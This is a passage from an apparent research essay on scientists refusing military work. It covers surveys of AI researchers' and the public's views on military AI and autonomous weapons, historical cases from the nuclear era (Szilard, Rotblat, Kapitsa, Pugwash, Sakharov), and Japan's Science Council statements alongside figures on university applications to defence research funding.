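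The closest question was how governments should change their funding for different areas of AI. Respondents clearly favoured healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about the military. The paper does not break this down by country. A researcher who wants the military to receive less money may still take a grant from it, particularly where other grants are scarce.

Two-thirds of respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their real-world effects. But when respondents named their greatest worry, nearly a quarter of the answers concerned how others would use or misuse the technology. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence that researchers believe in a "division of moral labour". On this view, they answer only for the science itself, and everyone else answers for its applications. Researchers who divide responsibility this way have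 less reason to refuse work, because someone else decides how to use the technology.

### Surveys in China

Chinese surveys offer only hints about what researchers there would refuse. In April 2023, 566 people in China gave their views on a proposed pause in the development of large AI models. About 27% were in favour, 31% were against, and 30% doubted that a pause would work. The last group is the most relevant to a pledge, because they might accept a pause if they expected foreign laboratories to join. They may equally have doubted that anybody could enforce it. Respondents were judging a pause in civilian research, and they did not have to say what work they would give up themselves.

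Students' opinions matter too, because students will replace anyone who refuses. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* surveyed students at Tsinghua University, among others. It found that 80% of respondents agreed that AI will do society more good than harm, and only 7% thought the harms could prevail. The Jamestown Foundation, the American research institute that published the survey, noted that public data on Chinese opinion about AI are rare. In a 2022 Ipsos poll, 78% of Chinese respondents but only 35% of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI. A student who is optimistic about AI could still object to a weapon, but the next survey shows that among the general public, such optimism goes together with support for military AI.

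China has an active debate about the ethics of military AI. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) identify three recurring principles in official, military and academic writing: ethical standards depend on each state's sovereignty and are not universal; human control is essential, but the Communist Party leads it; and the rules stay deliberately ambiguous so that China can cooperate abroad without giving up freedom of action. The organisers of the KAIST boycott also demanded human control. A Chinese engineer who sincerely believes in it could take it to mean control by the Party, and would then see no reason to refuse to build a weapon that the Party commands.

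### What the public would accept

Public opinion affects how relatives, neighbours and politicians respond to a researcher who refuses work. In the United States, AI researchers trust the military much less than the public does. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers working there gave the American military 0.73 on a trust scale from 0 to 3. A separate 2018 survey of the American public found an average of 1.56, which made the military one of the most trusted institutions. An American researcher who refuses on principle to work for the military is taking a position that many fellow citizens do not share.

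*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, with 1,000 each in China, Taiwan, the United States, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system received the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain (3.89). Respondents would probably have opposed an attacking weapon more strongly.

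Support was higher in China and Taiwan than in the European countries, and people there distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses. Fear of giving the wrong answer could inflate the Chinese figures, but it can hardly explain the similar pattern in Taiwan, a democracy. Both societies have lived for decades with the possibility of a war between them, and that may matter more than their form of government.

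Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support, and for even less once Jungherr and colleagues controlled for individuals' views on AI and the use of force. If researchers resemble the public in this respect, most countries have plenty who would object to an autonomous weapon, and the countries differ mainly in whether those people can organise, speak and leave. The survey did not cover Russia, Israel, India or South Korea, so these findings may not hold for some of the states most involved in military AI.

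The belief that AI benefits society was the best predictor of support for military AI. Each one-point increase in that belief was associated with a 0.45-point increase in support, compared with 0.17 for hawkishness (readiness to use military force). Contrary to the study's hypothesis, people who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive. The study's suggested explanation is that some people regard AI as dangerous and conclude that their own army should have it. Warnings about powerful AI could therefore bring a pledge fewer supporters than its organisers hope, at least among the public.

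People who morally objected to machines that kill did not measurably differ from others in their support for the six uses as a whole, but they were less supportive of the fully autonomous defence system. Similarly, conference authors objected strongly to autonomous weapons and hardly at all to logistics.

*Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment on public support for autonomous weapons in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The experiment varied what people learned about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk affected people in much the same way in all four countries, while the identity of the enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents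 were the most supportive overall.

An older poll complicates that ranking. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* gives these results for five of the countries:

| Country | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| India | 50% | 37% |
| Israel | 41% | 41% |
| China | 32% | 60% |
| United States | 24% | 52% |
| Britain | 21% | 54% |

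A larger share of respondents in China than in the United States supported autonomous weapons, and a larger share also opposed them, because fewer were neutral or undecided. Whether the Chinese public counts as more permissive therefore depends partly on which group one compares. Indian opinion was more clearly permissive, with half of respondents in favour, so an Indian researcher who refused to work on such weapons would have found less public sympathy than a British or American one. These are the views of ordinary citizens from some years ago, and researchers in the same country may think quite differently.

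### When a rival builds them

Americans are more likely to support developing AI weapons if another country is doing so. In a Gallup poll of 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that support rose to 53% when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was working on them. Strong support rose from 12% to 25%. Brookings found a similar effect among 2,000 American internet users in August 2018, before the current race in AI. The Gallup question covered any weapon that uses AI, including those that a person controls.

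It would be useful to know whether researchers react in the same way, because the objection that a pledge only holds back free countries would be stronger if its signers abandoned it on learning of a rival's project. The 2019 question about weapons did not mention a rival, so the 31% may include people who would refuse only if nobody else was building the weapon. One result suggests that researchers would be harder to sway than the public. When Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to rate the importance of 13 problems in managing AI from 0 to 3, competition between the United States and China came last, at 1.77, whereas the American public rated it 2.52. Researchers with a first degree from China rated it 2.26, and those with one from the United States rated it 1.90. But researchers who considered competition less important in 2019 might still abandon a pledge in a crisis.

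Two American polls from early 2026 show how much question wording matters. In February, 49% of 1,976 adults favoured researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and 21% favoured deployment, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The 2018 pledge forbids development as well as use, so a researcher who keeps it refuses work that about half of Americans would allow. In March, a poll for ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, found 66% in favour of safeguards against both domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Because the question combined the two, someone concerned only about surveillance would have answered yes.

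### From an answer to a resignation

The results of all the surveys of researchers depend on who chose to reply. If none of the people who ignored the 2019 invitation would resign over autonomous weapons, the true share among everyone invited would be about 5%, instead of the 31% found among respondents. If all of them would resign, it would be 88%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone isn't enough to determine the true share. Zhang and colleagues compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents and found that respondents were more often academics or doctoral students. This is slightly less of a concern for the weapons results, because academics and industry researchers gave the same answers about weapons. Respondents also had less impressive publication records, so the best-known researchers, whose departure would hurt a project most, were less likely to reply.

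People who dislike military work may be more eager to answer a survey about it, or may avoid the survey for fear of trouble. Aiken and colleagues tested this by removing the references to defence and national security from some of their invitations, and the response rate hardly changed. The topic does not seem to have deterred many people in the United States. The same may not be true in China, where a researcher at a state laboratory has more reason to ignore a foreign university's questions about the army.

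Those who do answer may overstate or understate their objections. In a department where everyone despises autonomous weapons, a doctoral student may exaggerate their own opposition. A Chinese researcher can safely say that such weapons should be banned, since the Chinese government itself endorses a narrow ban, but criticising colleagues who build weapons for the Chinese army is riskier. A promise of anonymity helps respondents answer frankly only if they believe it.

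Political scientists use list experiments to ask sensitive questions. Half the sample receives a list of, say, four harmless statements, and the other half receives the same four plus a fifth, "I would refuse to work on a weapon for the army." Respondents report only *how many* of the statements are true of them. Nobody can normally tell what an individual thinks, but the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who would refuse. The method needs a large sample. If people's totals typically vary by about one statement, 300 researchers would yield an estimate with a margin of error of some 23 percentage points. Reducing that to five points would take about 6,000 people, more than the entire worldwide sample of O'Donovan and colleagues.

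Even frank answers may not predict what researchers would do. In the 2019 survey, 74% opposed colleagues' work on autonomous weapons, 55% would avoid the work themselves, and 31% would resign or threaten to. Each step requires more of the respondent, and the last combines two very different acts, since people who threaten to resign keep their salary if the employer gives in, while those who resign lose it. About 45% said they would sign a petition, or three people for every two who would resign or threaten to. When Google's staff protested against a Pentagon contract in 2018, some 3,000 signed a petition and several resigned, a ratio of hundreds to one. The comparison is rough, because that contract was for image analysis rather than an autonomous weapon and most of the signers did not work on it, but it suggests that many more of the 31% would threaten to resign than would actually do so.

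Resigning is also harder for some researchers than for others. A third of the 2019 respondents were doctoral students, for whom leaving could mean losing years of work. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) urges AI researchers to refuse military funding where they can, but notes that junior researchers have less room to do so than tenured professors, and that international students may face additional risks when they protest. A Chinese student in America may depend on a visa as well as a supervisor, and so may have less freedom to refuse than an American student. Neither the 2019 survey nor its successors measured this.

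Refusing military money has probably also become harder since 2019. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite an estimate that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI-related spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023, or 95% of all such federal funding. Some military money funds basic research, which many scientists regard as having no particular application. The 42 respondents whom Aiken and colleagues asked about this distinction were more positive about Pentagon grants for basic research than for applied research. The 2019 survey explicitly described the project as a lethal autonomous weapon. If an employer or funder described the same work as object recognition or navigation, far fewer people might see a reason to refuse.

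## Nuclear physicists under Western and Soviet governments, and Pugwash

AI researchers have mostly answered survey questions about what they would do, whereas nuclear physicists actually had to decide, under two governments that treated dissent very differently. The physicists' first attempt at restraint, in 1939, covered only what they published and came before either government had a bomb project.

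### The attempt to keep fission secret

In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, learned that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus by hitting it with a neutron. If each split released two or more new neutrons, these could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. Szilard feared that Germany would build one first. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was studying the same question. As Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration*, he suggested that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing if uranium did emit neutrons and a chain reaction looked possible.

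Szilard proposed a moratorium on publishing while the experiments continued. Such a pact is very fragile because it fails if any laboratory able to get the result publishes it. If ten laboratories can make the measurement and each has an independent 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history, Szilard and Walter Zinn worked at Columbia University on borrowed money while Enrico Fermi ran similar experiments on another floor. In March, both teams found that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Fermi wanted to publish, but Szilard and Edward Teller did not, and Fermi agreed to go along with the majority.

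The Paris group went ahead and sent its first paper to *Nature* in early March. Szilard had told Joliot-Curie that he might send a cable if the matter became urgent, but none had arrived by then. When the Americans later pressed Joliot-Curie to stop publishing, he refused. Smyth writes in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of 1945, that the leading American and British physicists had agreed to stop. Joliot-Curie apparently refused because the *Physical Review* had published an American letter, sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. He could reasonably doubt that the others were keeping to the pact they wanted him to join.

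The proposal also went against what physicists believed about their profession. According to Physics Today (1976), even the scientists who felt most responsible for the consequences of their discoveries found secrecy abhorrent, because they thought it would distort science as well as slow it down. But open publication also drew attention to military uses. In April, within days of another Paris paper on the number of neutrons, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about a possible new explosive.

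Publication continued fairly freely for another year. In April 1940, as Smyth recounts, the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American journals printed, mainly to keep back papers on fission. The following month Louis Turner of Princeton asked Szilard whether to withhold a note on uranium-238 that pointed towards plutonium, then withheld it. Columbia kept back a measurement showing that pure graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor. The best evidence that the secrecy delayed anyone comes from Germany, where Walther Bothe obtained a misleading result for graphite and the German project relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of. The missing American measurement may have contributed to this, although the cost of very pure graphite also counted against it.

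Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had co-discovered the spontaneous fission of uranium, was serving as a Red Army lieutenant in 1942 when he noticed that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear topics. According to Scientific Russia, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to resume nuclear research and build one.

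The story probably exaggerates the letter's importance. Merkulov (1944), the Soviet commissar for state security, wrote to the secret police chief Lavrenty Beria that important data on the American work had arrived in 1942 and 1943. An archivist's summary of a letter to Beria from Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, gives both intelligence reports and urging from scientists as reasons for the small programme that Stalin started that winter. Openly published research had helped too. In February 1941, before the German invasion, Maslov (1941) had asked the defence commissar to organise military work on atomic energy, citing research papers, most of them published abroad.

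By 1940 the leading physicists in every country knew what to look for, so they could learn nearly as much from the absence of fission papers as from their publication. Withholding papers would have concealed more if it had begun in February 1939, as Szilard wanted.

### Rotblat and Kapitsa

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had moved to Britain, joined the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared a German bomb. Rotblat (2001) notes in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that Germany had practically abandoned its project as early as 1942. When it became clear that Germany was not close to a bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain at the end of 1944. Street, the secretary of British Pugwash, calls him the only scientist to leave the wartime project for moral reasons.

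American security officers suspected Rotblat of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He rebutted the charge, but had to promise not to discuss his reasons for leaving with his colleagues, who heard only that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his refusal could not encourage anyone else to follow. Rotblat thought most of the others carried on out of inertia, since they had come so far and wanted to see the result. He also thought the brutality of the war in the Far East persuaded some that the bomb would end it quickly.

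Pyotr Kapitsa had more to lose and less freedom. In 1934, after 13 years working in Cambridge, he visited home and the Soviet authorities refused to let him leave. They built an institute for him in Moscow and bought his Cambridge equipment. In August 1945 Stalin put him on the committee in charge of the atomic project, under Beria. Kapitsa wrote to Stalin in October and November. In the second letter he compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score, and asked to be released from the project. Stalin released him in December. The following August, Kapitsa lost his institute, officially because of failings in his work on producing oxygen. He spent about the next eight years doing experiments in an outbuilding of his country house.

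| Question | Rotblat | Kapitsa |
|---|---|---|
| Could he organise without state approval? | Yes, after the war. He helped lead an association of British atomic scientists | No |
| Could he object in public? | Not at Los Alamos, but freely after the war, except about secrets | No. He wrote privately to Stalin |
| Could he quit and keep a career? | Yes. He returned to Liverpool University and later became a professor in London | He left the project, but lost his institute until 1955 |
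| Could he leave the country? | Yes | No |
| Could he find other funding? | Yes, in universities and medical physics | No. The state was the only paymaster |

In his letters of 1945, Kapitsa complained that Beria did not respect scientists, and that the bomb project was copying the American route when a cheaper Soviet one might exist. He wanted scientists to have more say over how the country built its bomb. In 1950 he wrote to another Soviet leader, Georgy Malenkov, about powerful beams of energy as a defence against attack, which suggests that he had no general objection to military research. Some later admirers have seen him as a conscientious objector, a more flattering reading than the letters support.

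Some evidence suggests that Kapitsa also had moral objections. In late 1945 he argued that thinking of atomic energy mainly as a bomb was like thinking of electricity mainly as the electric chair. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Union after Stalin, recalled that Kapitsa turned down military work in the 1950s. But according to Khrushchev, Kapitsa's stated reason was that secret work keeps a scientist's name out of print. The absence of a moral argument in the letters proves little, because nobody could safely have told Stalin that the bomb was wrong. The detailed complaints about Beria are much better evidence of Kapitsa's motive, and they are enough to explain the request.

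Others kept working out of fear. Lev Landau, the theorist whom Kapitsa had got out of prison in 1939, did calculations for the Soviet bomb while Stalin was alive. A colleague recalled that after Stalin died in 1953, Landau said he was no longer afraid and would not do this work any more.

Neither Rotblat's departure nor Kapitsa's stopped the project he left from building a bomb. The United States tested its first about seven months after Rotblat sailed, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. Los Alamos had many other physicists by the time Rotblat left. The Soviet project already had Kurchatov at its head, and stolen American designs left it less to invent, so it had less need for an original physicist like Kapitsa.

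### Pugwash and its invitations

Rotblat took a different approach and spent much of the rest of his life bringing together scientists whom their governments might listen to. In July 1955 he chaired the London press conference at which the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto against nuclear war. Its eleven signatories included Albert Einstein, who had signed just before his death, but no Soviet citizens. The Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn had received a draft. In a cautiously positive reply that the Party leadership had approved, he asked to meet and edit the text first.

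The signatories called on scientists to hold a conference. It took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton offered a house and paid the bills. Twenty-two scientists came from ten countries on both sides of the Cold War. About 70% were physicists, several of whom had worked on the American bomb. Rotblat and the other organisers thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement. Instead, the participants founded a permanent series, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs.

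Pugwash did not ask scientists to refuse weapons work. Eighteen West German physicists had publicly refused it in April 1957, but the scientists who met in Nova Scotia that year promised only to keep talking. A refusal pledge would have kept away the people the organisers most wanted. Anatoly Aleksandrov, for example, attended the 1960 conference in Moscow just after succeeding Kurchatov as director of the Soviet Institute of Atomic Energy, and a pledge would have forced him to choose between his post and the meeting.

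*The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020), the introduction to a history of the movement, explains that participants came by invitation only. A small Continuing Committee chose them, often on a personal recommendation. It looked for a range of political views among Western scientists and, where possible, for people with connections in government. Everyone represented only themselves. Most sessions were private, with no journalists present. Today's dialogues between Chinese and Western AI scientists use a similar format.

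### Individuals with instructions

Soviet participants attended Pugwash as individuals, but the leadership of the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the four members of the 1957 delegation. Three belonged to the Academy of Sciences, among them Alexander Topchiev, a chemist and long-standing Party member who ran much of the Academy's business. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, came as a translator and watched the others for the KGB. Fabian Lüscher documents these arrangements from the records of the Soviet Pugwash committee in a chapter of Kraft and Sachse (2020), *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*.

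Before each conference the Soviet delegates received written directives. Those for the second meeting, in Canada in 1958, ran to twelve pages and covered almost every eventuality. The delegates had to press for an end to nuclear tests, mention the Sputnik satellite, and maintain that civilian nuclear plants posed no danger. At the third meeting, in Austria that September, they were to get the participants to condemn American and British operations in the Middle East. Afterwards the delegates reported to the Academy and the Party, taking care to show that they had followed the official line.

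The Party also organised scientists at home. In August 1957, on its orders, 198 Soviet scientists signed a statement supporting their government's latest proposal for an uninspected halt to nuclear tests. The following month more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in Moscow to oppose nuclear weapons. The Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov told them that Soviet scientists were happy to hold the same view as their government. The number of signatures does not show what the scientists thought, because the state had asked them to sign.

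Yet the delegates had views of their own. In 1960 the Soviet government planned a world congress on disarmament in Moscow, and Topchiev formally asked the Continuing Committee to send representatives. Rotblat opposed this because taking part in obvious propaganda would have discredited Pugwash in the West, and the committee declined. Rotblat recalls that Topchiev afterwards took him aside and thanked him warmly for opposing it.

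Topchiev also passed Western scientists' ideas to the Soviet leadership. At the 1958 meeting in Canada, Szilard suggested informal talks between ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists. Topchiev took the idea to Khrushchev, with the support of Kurchatov and the minister responsible for nuclear weapons, and the Party leadership agreed within weeks. The talks finally began after the Moscow conference of 1960 and grew into a regular Soviet-American study group on disarmament. In 1959 Topchiev forwarded a paper in which Szilard defended a balance of nuclear terror, a view that the Party rejected. Topchiev advised against publishing it in the Soviet press because it would need sharp editorial criticism, which might damage relations with Szilard. Lüscher concludes that the delegates were loyal both to the Party and to their foreign colleagues, and had to satisfy both to keep attending.

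It is difficult to know how far the delegates departed from their directives over dinner, because informal conversations left few records. The delegates wanted permission to travel again, so their written reports probably exaggerate their obedience.

### Western governments at the same table

Western scientists were not entirely free of political pressure either. In Britain, Rotblat's Atomic Scientists Association lost its influence after the government decided to build a bomb, because vice presidents close to the establishment in effect vetoed any anti-nuclear statement. The United States denied the chemist Linus Pauling a passport in 1952, and in 1954 it withdrew the security clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos. Paul Rubinson, in another chapter of Kraft and Sachse, reports that a French scientist's American visa came too late for a conference in 1958. The scientist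 suspected that earlier pacifist activities had caused the delay. In 1961 a Senate subcommittee under Thomas Dodd portrayed the Pugwash meetings as tools of Soviet propaganda and their American participants as dupes.

American officials attacked the meetings but also used them. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who attended the 1960 conference in Moscow, reported to the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work towards a ban on nuclear tests. He became President Kennedy's science adviser soon afterwards, and later wrote that his Soviet contacts had been very important in achieving the partial test ban of 1963. But in the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of an official arms-control advisory board to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash, according to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019).

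The US government could put pressure on American participants without giving orders. President Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, refused to arrange the customary presidential greeting for the 1964 conference, and the senior American participants took this as a warning. After the next meeting, in Venice, the physicist Bernard Feld admitted in a letter that he had taken a more "establishment" line than usual because many people in Washington seemed to regard the conference as a test.

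The American group also struggled to raise funds. It distanced itself from Eaton, whose praise for the Soviet Union had become an embarrassment, but it still needed his money. In 1967 a fund-raiser asked Eaton for $10,000 after wondering whether he now counted as one of the "untouchables".

An American who annoyed the White House could thus lose influence, money or a security clearance, but could usually go on teaching and criticising the government. In the Soviet Union, the same people controlled a member's job, travel and permission to speak.

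### From a conference paper to the 1972 treaty

The effect most often claimed for Pugwash is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's nuclear missiles. The argument behind the treaty is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose that each side has 1,000 missiles and that a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the other side's. The 100 survivors are enough to make the attacker think again. If the attacker also has a defence that stops 80% of incoming missiles, only 20 get through. To get 100 through again, the other side needs 5,000 missiles. In general, a country with N missiles can deliver

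N(1 − k)(1 − d)

in retaliation, where k is the share that the attack destroys and d the share that the defence stops. A defence may therefore lead the rival to build more missiles, and in a crisis may tempt its owner to strike first, since it works best against a weakened reply.

Soviet officials had long found this reasoning perverse, because it seemed odd to call a defence that shoots down missiles a threat. Soviet members of Pugwash thought much the same at first. According to Evangelista and colleagues, the Americans worked hard to persuade them that both sides should limit defences so that each could still retaliate. The argument then spread roughly as follows.

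1. In early 1964, at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on how missile defence would feed the arms race. The Soviet participants did not accept it.
2. Over the next few years, American scientists repeated the case at Pugwash and in the smaller study group that had grown out of Szilard's proposal. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who took over the Soviet Pugwash group in 1964, was a vice president of the Academy and could take the argument to officials.
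3. In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it angrily.
4. When the study group met in Moscow that December, the Americans found their Soviet colleagues much more receptive.
5. In mid-1968 the Soviet government agreed to talks that would cover missile defence. These opened in November 1969, and the two countries signed the treaty in May 1972. It allowed each of them two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece.

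Kosygin was also linked to Pugwash through his daughter Liudmila Gvishiani, a specialist on the United States. She attended several of its meetings in the late 1960s and early 1970s, according to a commentary by Matthew Evangelista in Kraft and Sachse's book.

Evangelista, a political scientist who worked in the Moscow archives, made the fullest case for the movement's influence in his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*. He argued that the centralised Soviet system made it hard for outsiders to reach senior decision-makers, but that an idea that did reach them could have a large effect because few people could block it. Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that a community of American strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control, won over their own government, and then taught the theory to Soviet experts. He likened Pugwash to a "switchboard" that connected the two groups.

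Historians have been more cautious about Pugwash's influence. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, think the movement arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may also have influenced policy directly. They point out that many relevant documents remain classified and that informal talks are hard to trace. Participants and people close to them also wrote much of the earlier history. The movement's own claims go further. Street writes that it has been widely credited with laying the foundations for several treaties, including the partial test ban and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book on its recent history, write of a "modest impact on world politics".

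One of Evangelista's most valuable documents shows the difficulty. Millionshchikov drafted this report for the Academy's leadership in September 1972, four months after the signing, to justify continued government support for Pugwash. He knew a great deal about what had happened, but he also had every reason to claim credit for it.

Other explanations also fit the sequence of events. Soviet scientists had been hearing the argument for more than three years when Kosygin dismissed it. Between his outburst and the Soviet agreement to talks, the United States announced its own missile defence, and the Soviet Union had good reason to fear losing a race against American technology. The Soviet system around Moscow was expensive and did not work well. The Soviet government could have wanted a treaty for these reasons alone, even if it had no interest in the theory. McNamara had also made the case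 through official channels.

On this evidence, Pugwash likely made the treaty easier to reach, but probably did not cause it. By 1969 Moscow had senior scientists who understood the American position and could explain it to their leaders as sincere. The treaty is one of the few cases in which scientists can plausibly claim to have helped limit a weapon system on both sides at once. They did this by persuading officials, not by refusing to work. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

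### Sakharov

Andrei Sakharov, the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, at first tried to persuade the government from within. Lüscher credits him with a part in the Soviet decision to suspend nuclear tests in March 1958. When Sakharov objected to new tests in 1961, Khrushchev told him in front of other officials to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov went on designing weapons. In July 1967, a month after Kosygin's outburst, he wrote to the Party leadership urging it to accept limits on missile defence and asking permission to publish an article on the subject, but the Party refused.

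In 1968 Sakharov stopped relying on appeals to officials and let an essay on peace and intellectual freedom circulate in typescript. *The New York Times* printed it that July. In it he warned against missile defence, a position his government accepted in a treaty four years later, and called for free debate in the Soviet Union. The authorities barred him from secret work, but he found a modest research post in Moscow and kept it even as his criticism grew sharper. In 1975 they refused to let him travel to Oslo to collect the Nobel Peace Prize. In January 1980, after he had condemned the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, they sent him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, where he lived under police watch for almost seven years.

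Rotblat lists eight eminent Soviet participants in Pugwash who, he says, were not afraid to speak their mind, whether or not they agreed with official policy. Five of the eight were still alive in August 1973, when forty members of the Academy signed a letter in *Pravda* denouncing Sakharov. Four of the five signed it: Skobeltsyn, Semenov, Nikolai Bogolyubov and Alexander Vinogradov. Kapitsa, who had once lost his institute and got it back, did not. Rotblat may well be right that these men spoke frankly behind closed doors in London or Venice, but at home most of those still alive publicly gave the state the support it wanted.

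Victor Weisskopf, an American physicist who attended the first conference, saw an advantage in the Soviet delegates' closeness to power. In his memoirs, as Lüscher recounts, he wrote that they always represented their government's position, while Western scientists could express their own, but that talking to the Soviets gave direct access to the people who made policy. Because Topchiev represented his government, he could put Szilard's proposal on Khrushchev's desk, but he could never have published Sakharov's essay. After 1968 Sakharov could write what he believed, but hardly anyone in the Soviet government would listen until Mikhail Gorbachev telephoned him in Gorky in December 1986 to say that he could come home.

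Pugwash still holds conferences. About 150 people from 38 countries attended the one in Hiroshima in November 2025, according to Hiroshima Prefecture. Pugwash's leadership condemned the American and Israeli attack on Iran in March 2026 and called on all sides to stop fighting (Pugwash, 2026). Pugwash also reports that its secretary general, Karen Hallberg, has addressed a conference on nuclear nonproliferation in Moscow.

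## University bans on military research in Japan and Germany

When Rotblat left Los Alamos, he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why. Scientists in Japan and Germany later made refusing military research a standing rule of their institutions, which left those who refused less isolated. Researchers in both democracies may organise, object in public, resign and emigrate. The rules therefore never had to withstand the kind of pressure that Kapitsa and Sakharov faced, but they have still weakened.

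### Three statements from the Science Council of Japan

The Science Council of Japan was founded in 1949. According to The Japan Times (2017), it had 210 members representing some 840,000 of the country's researchers, and it worked independently although it belonged to the Cabinet Office. In 1950 the Council declared that scientists would never take part in research for the purpose of war. The historian of science Tadaaki Kimoto recalls that Japanese scientists had worked on poison gas, biological weapons, death rays and atomic bombs during the Second World War, and that some had experimented on human beings. The Council renewed its vow in 1967, after it emerged that the American military had helped pay for a conference of the Physical Society of Japan.

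This took the form of a refusal pledge, but 210 people made it on behalf of hundreds of thousands of researchers, who did not sign it individually. The Council had no power to discipline a professor or a university that ignored it. Companies such as Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had made no such pledge and went on to design fighter aircraft for Japan's armed forces. The wording was also open to dispute, because Japan's forces exist officially for self-defence and a physicist who improved their radar could deny that the research was for the purpose of war.

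In 2015 the defence ministry opened a fund for outside research, and the Science Council of Japan had to decide whether the old vow still held. Komorida, a member of the committee that considered the question, writes in *The Socience Counsil of Japan on ATLA research fund, Ministry of Defense* that the Council set it up in June 2016. The result was the Council's *Statement on Research for Military Security*, dated 24 March 2017, which affirmed both earlier statements and asked each university to set up a system for reviewing, on technical and ethical grounds, any proposal that might serve military research. It did not tell anyone to avoid the fund. In France Diplomatie's *Grand débat autour de la recherche à des fins militaires*, French diplomats interpreted it as a call for caution.

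The Council objected mainly to government control. It complained that defence officials, not outside experts, managed ongoing projects, and it feared limits on publication. The ministry's procurement agency (防衛装備庁) says in its guide for applicants, *令和８年度 安全保障技術研究推進制度 公募要領 説明資料* (2026), that outside experts choose the projects, officials do not interfere in the research, and researchers may publish their results. The two accounts are partly compatible, since outside experts may choose a project that an official then supervises.

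### What the application figures show

A defence official, 阿曽沼 (2015), explained in *防衛省によるデュアルユース技術取り込みのための新たな仕組み「安全保障技術研究推進制度」の創設について* that the fund was meant to bring in dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The ministry publishes the number of applications by type of institution, and these figures can be used to test whether the norm changed what researchers did. The figures up to 2025 come from the ministry's own summary, 防衛省's *安全保障技術研究推進制度 令和７年度の応募状況について* (2025). Those for 2026 come from the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, as reported in J-CAST ニュース's *小泉進次郎防衛相、防衛研究への大学応募急増を歓迎 「姿勢は明らかに変わってきた」* (2026).

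| Year | Applications from universities | From public institutes and companies | Universities' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58 | 51 | 53% |
| 2016 | 23 | 21 | 52% |
| 2017 | 22 | 82 | 21% |
| 2018 | 12 | 61 | 16% |
| 2019 | 9 | 92 | 9% |
| 2020 | 9 | 111 | 8% |
| 2021 | 12 | 79 | 13% |
| 2022 | 11 | 91 | 11% |
| 2023 | 23 | 96 | 19% |
| 2024 | 44 | 159 | 22% |
| 2025 | 123 | 217 | 36% |
| 2026 | 291 | 269 | 52% |

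University applications fell from 58 to 9 in four years, with most of the fall coming between the first two rounds, before the Council adopted its 2017 statement. Companies had made no pledge, and their applications fell even faster between those rounds, from 29 to 10. The ministry had accepted only nine of the 109 proposals in the first round, which probably discouraged all kinds of applicants.

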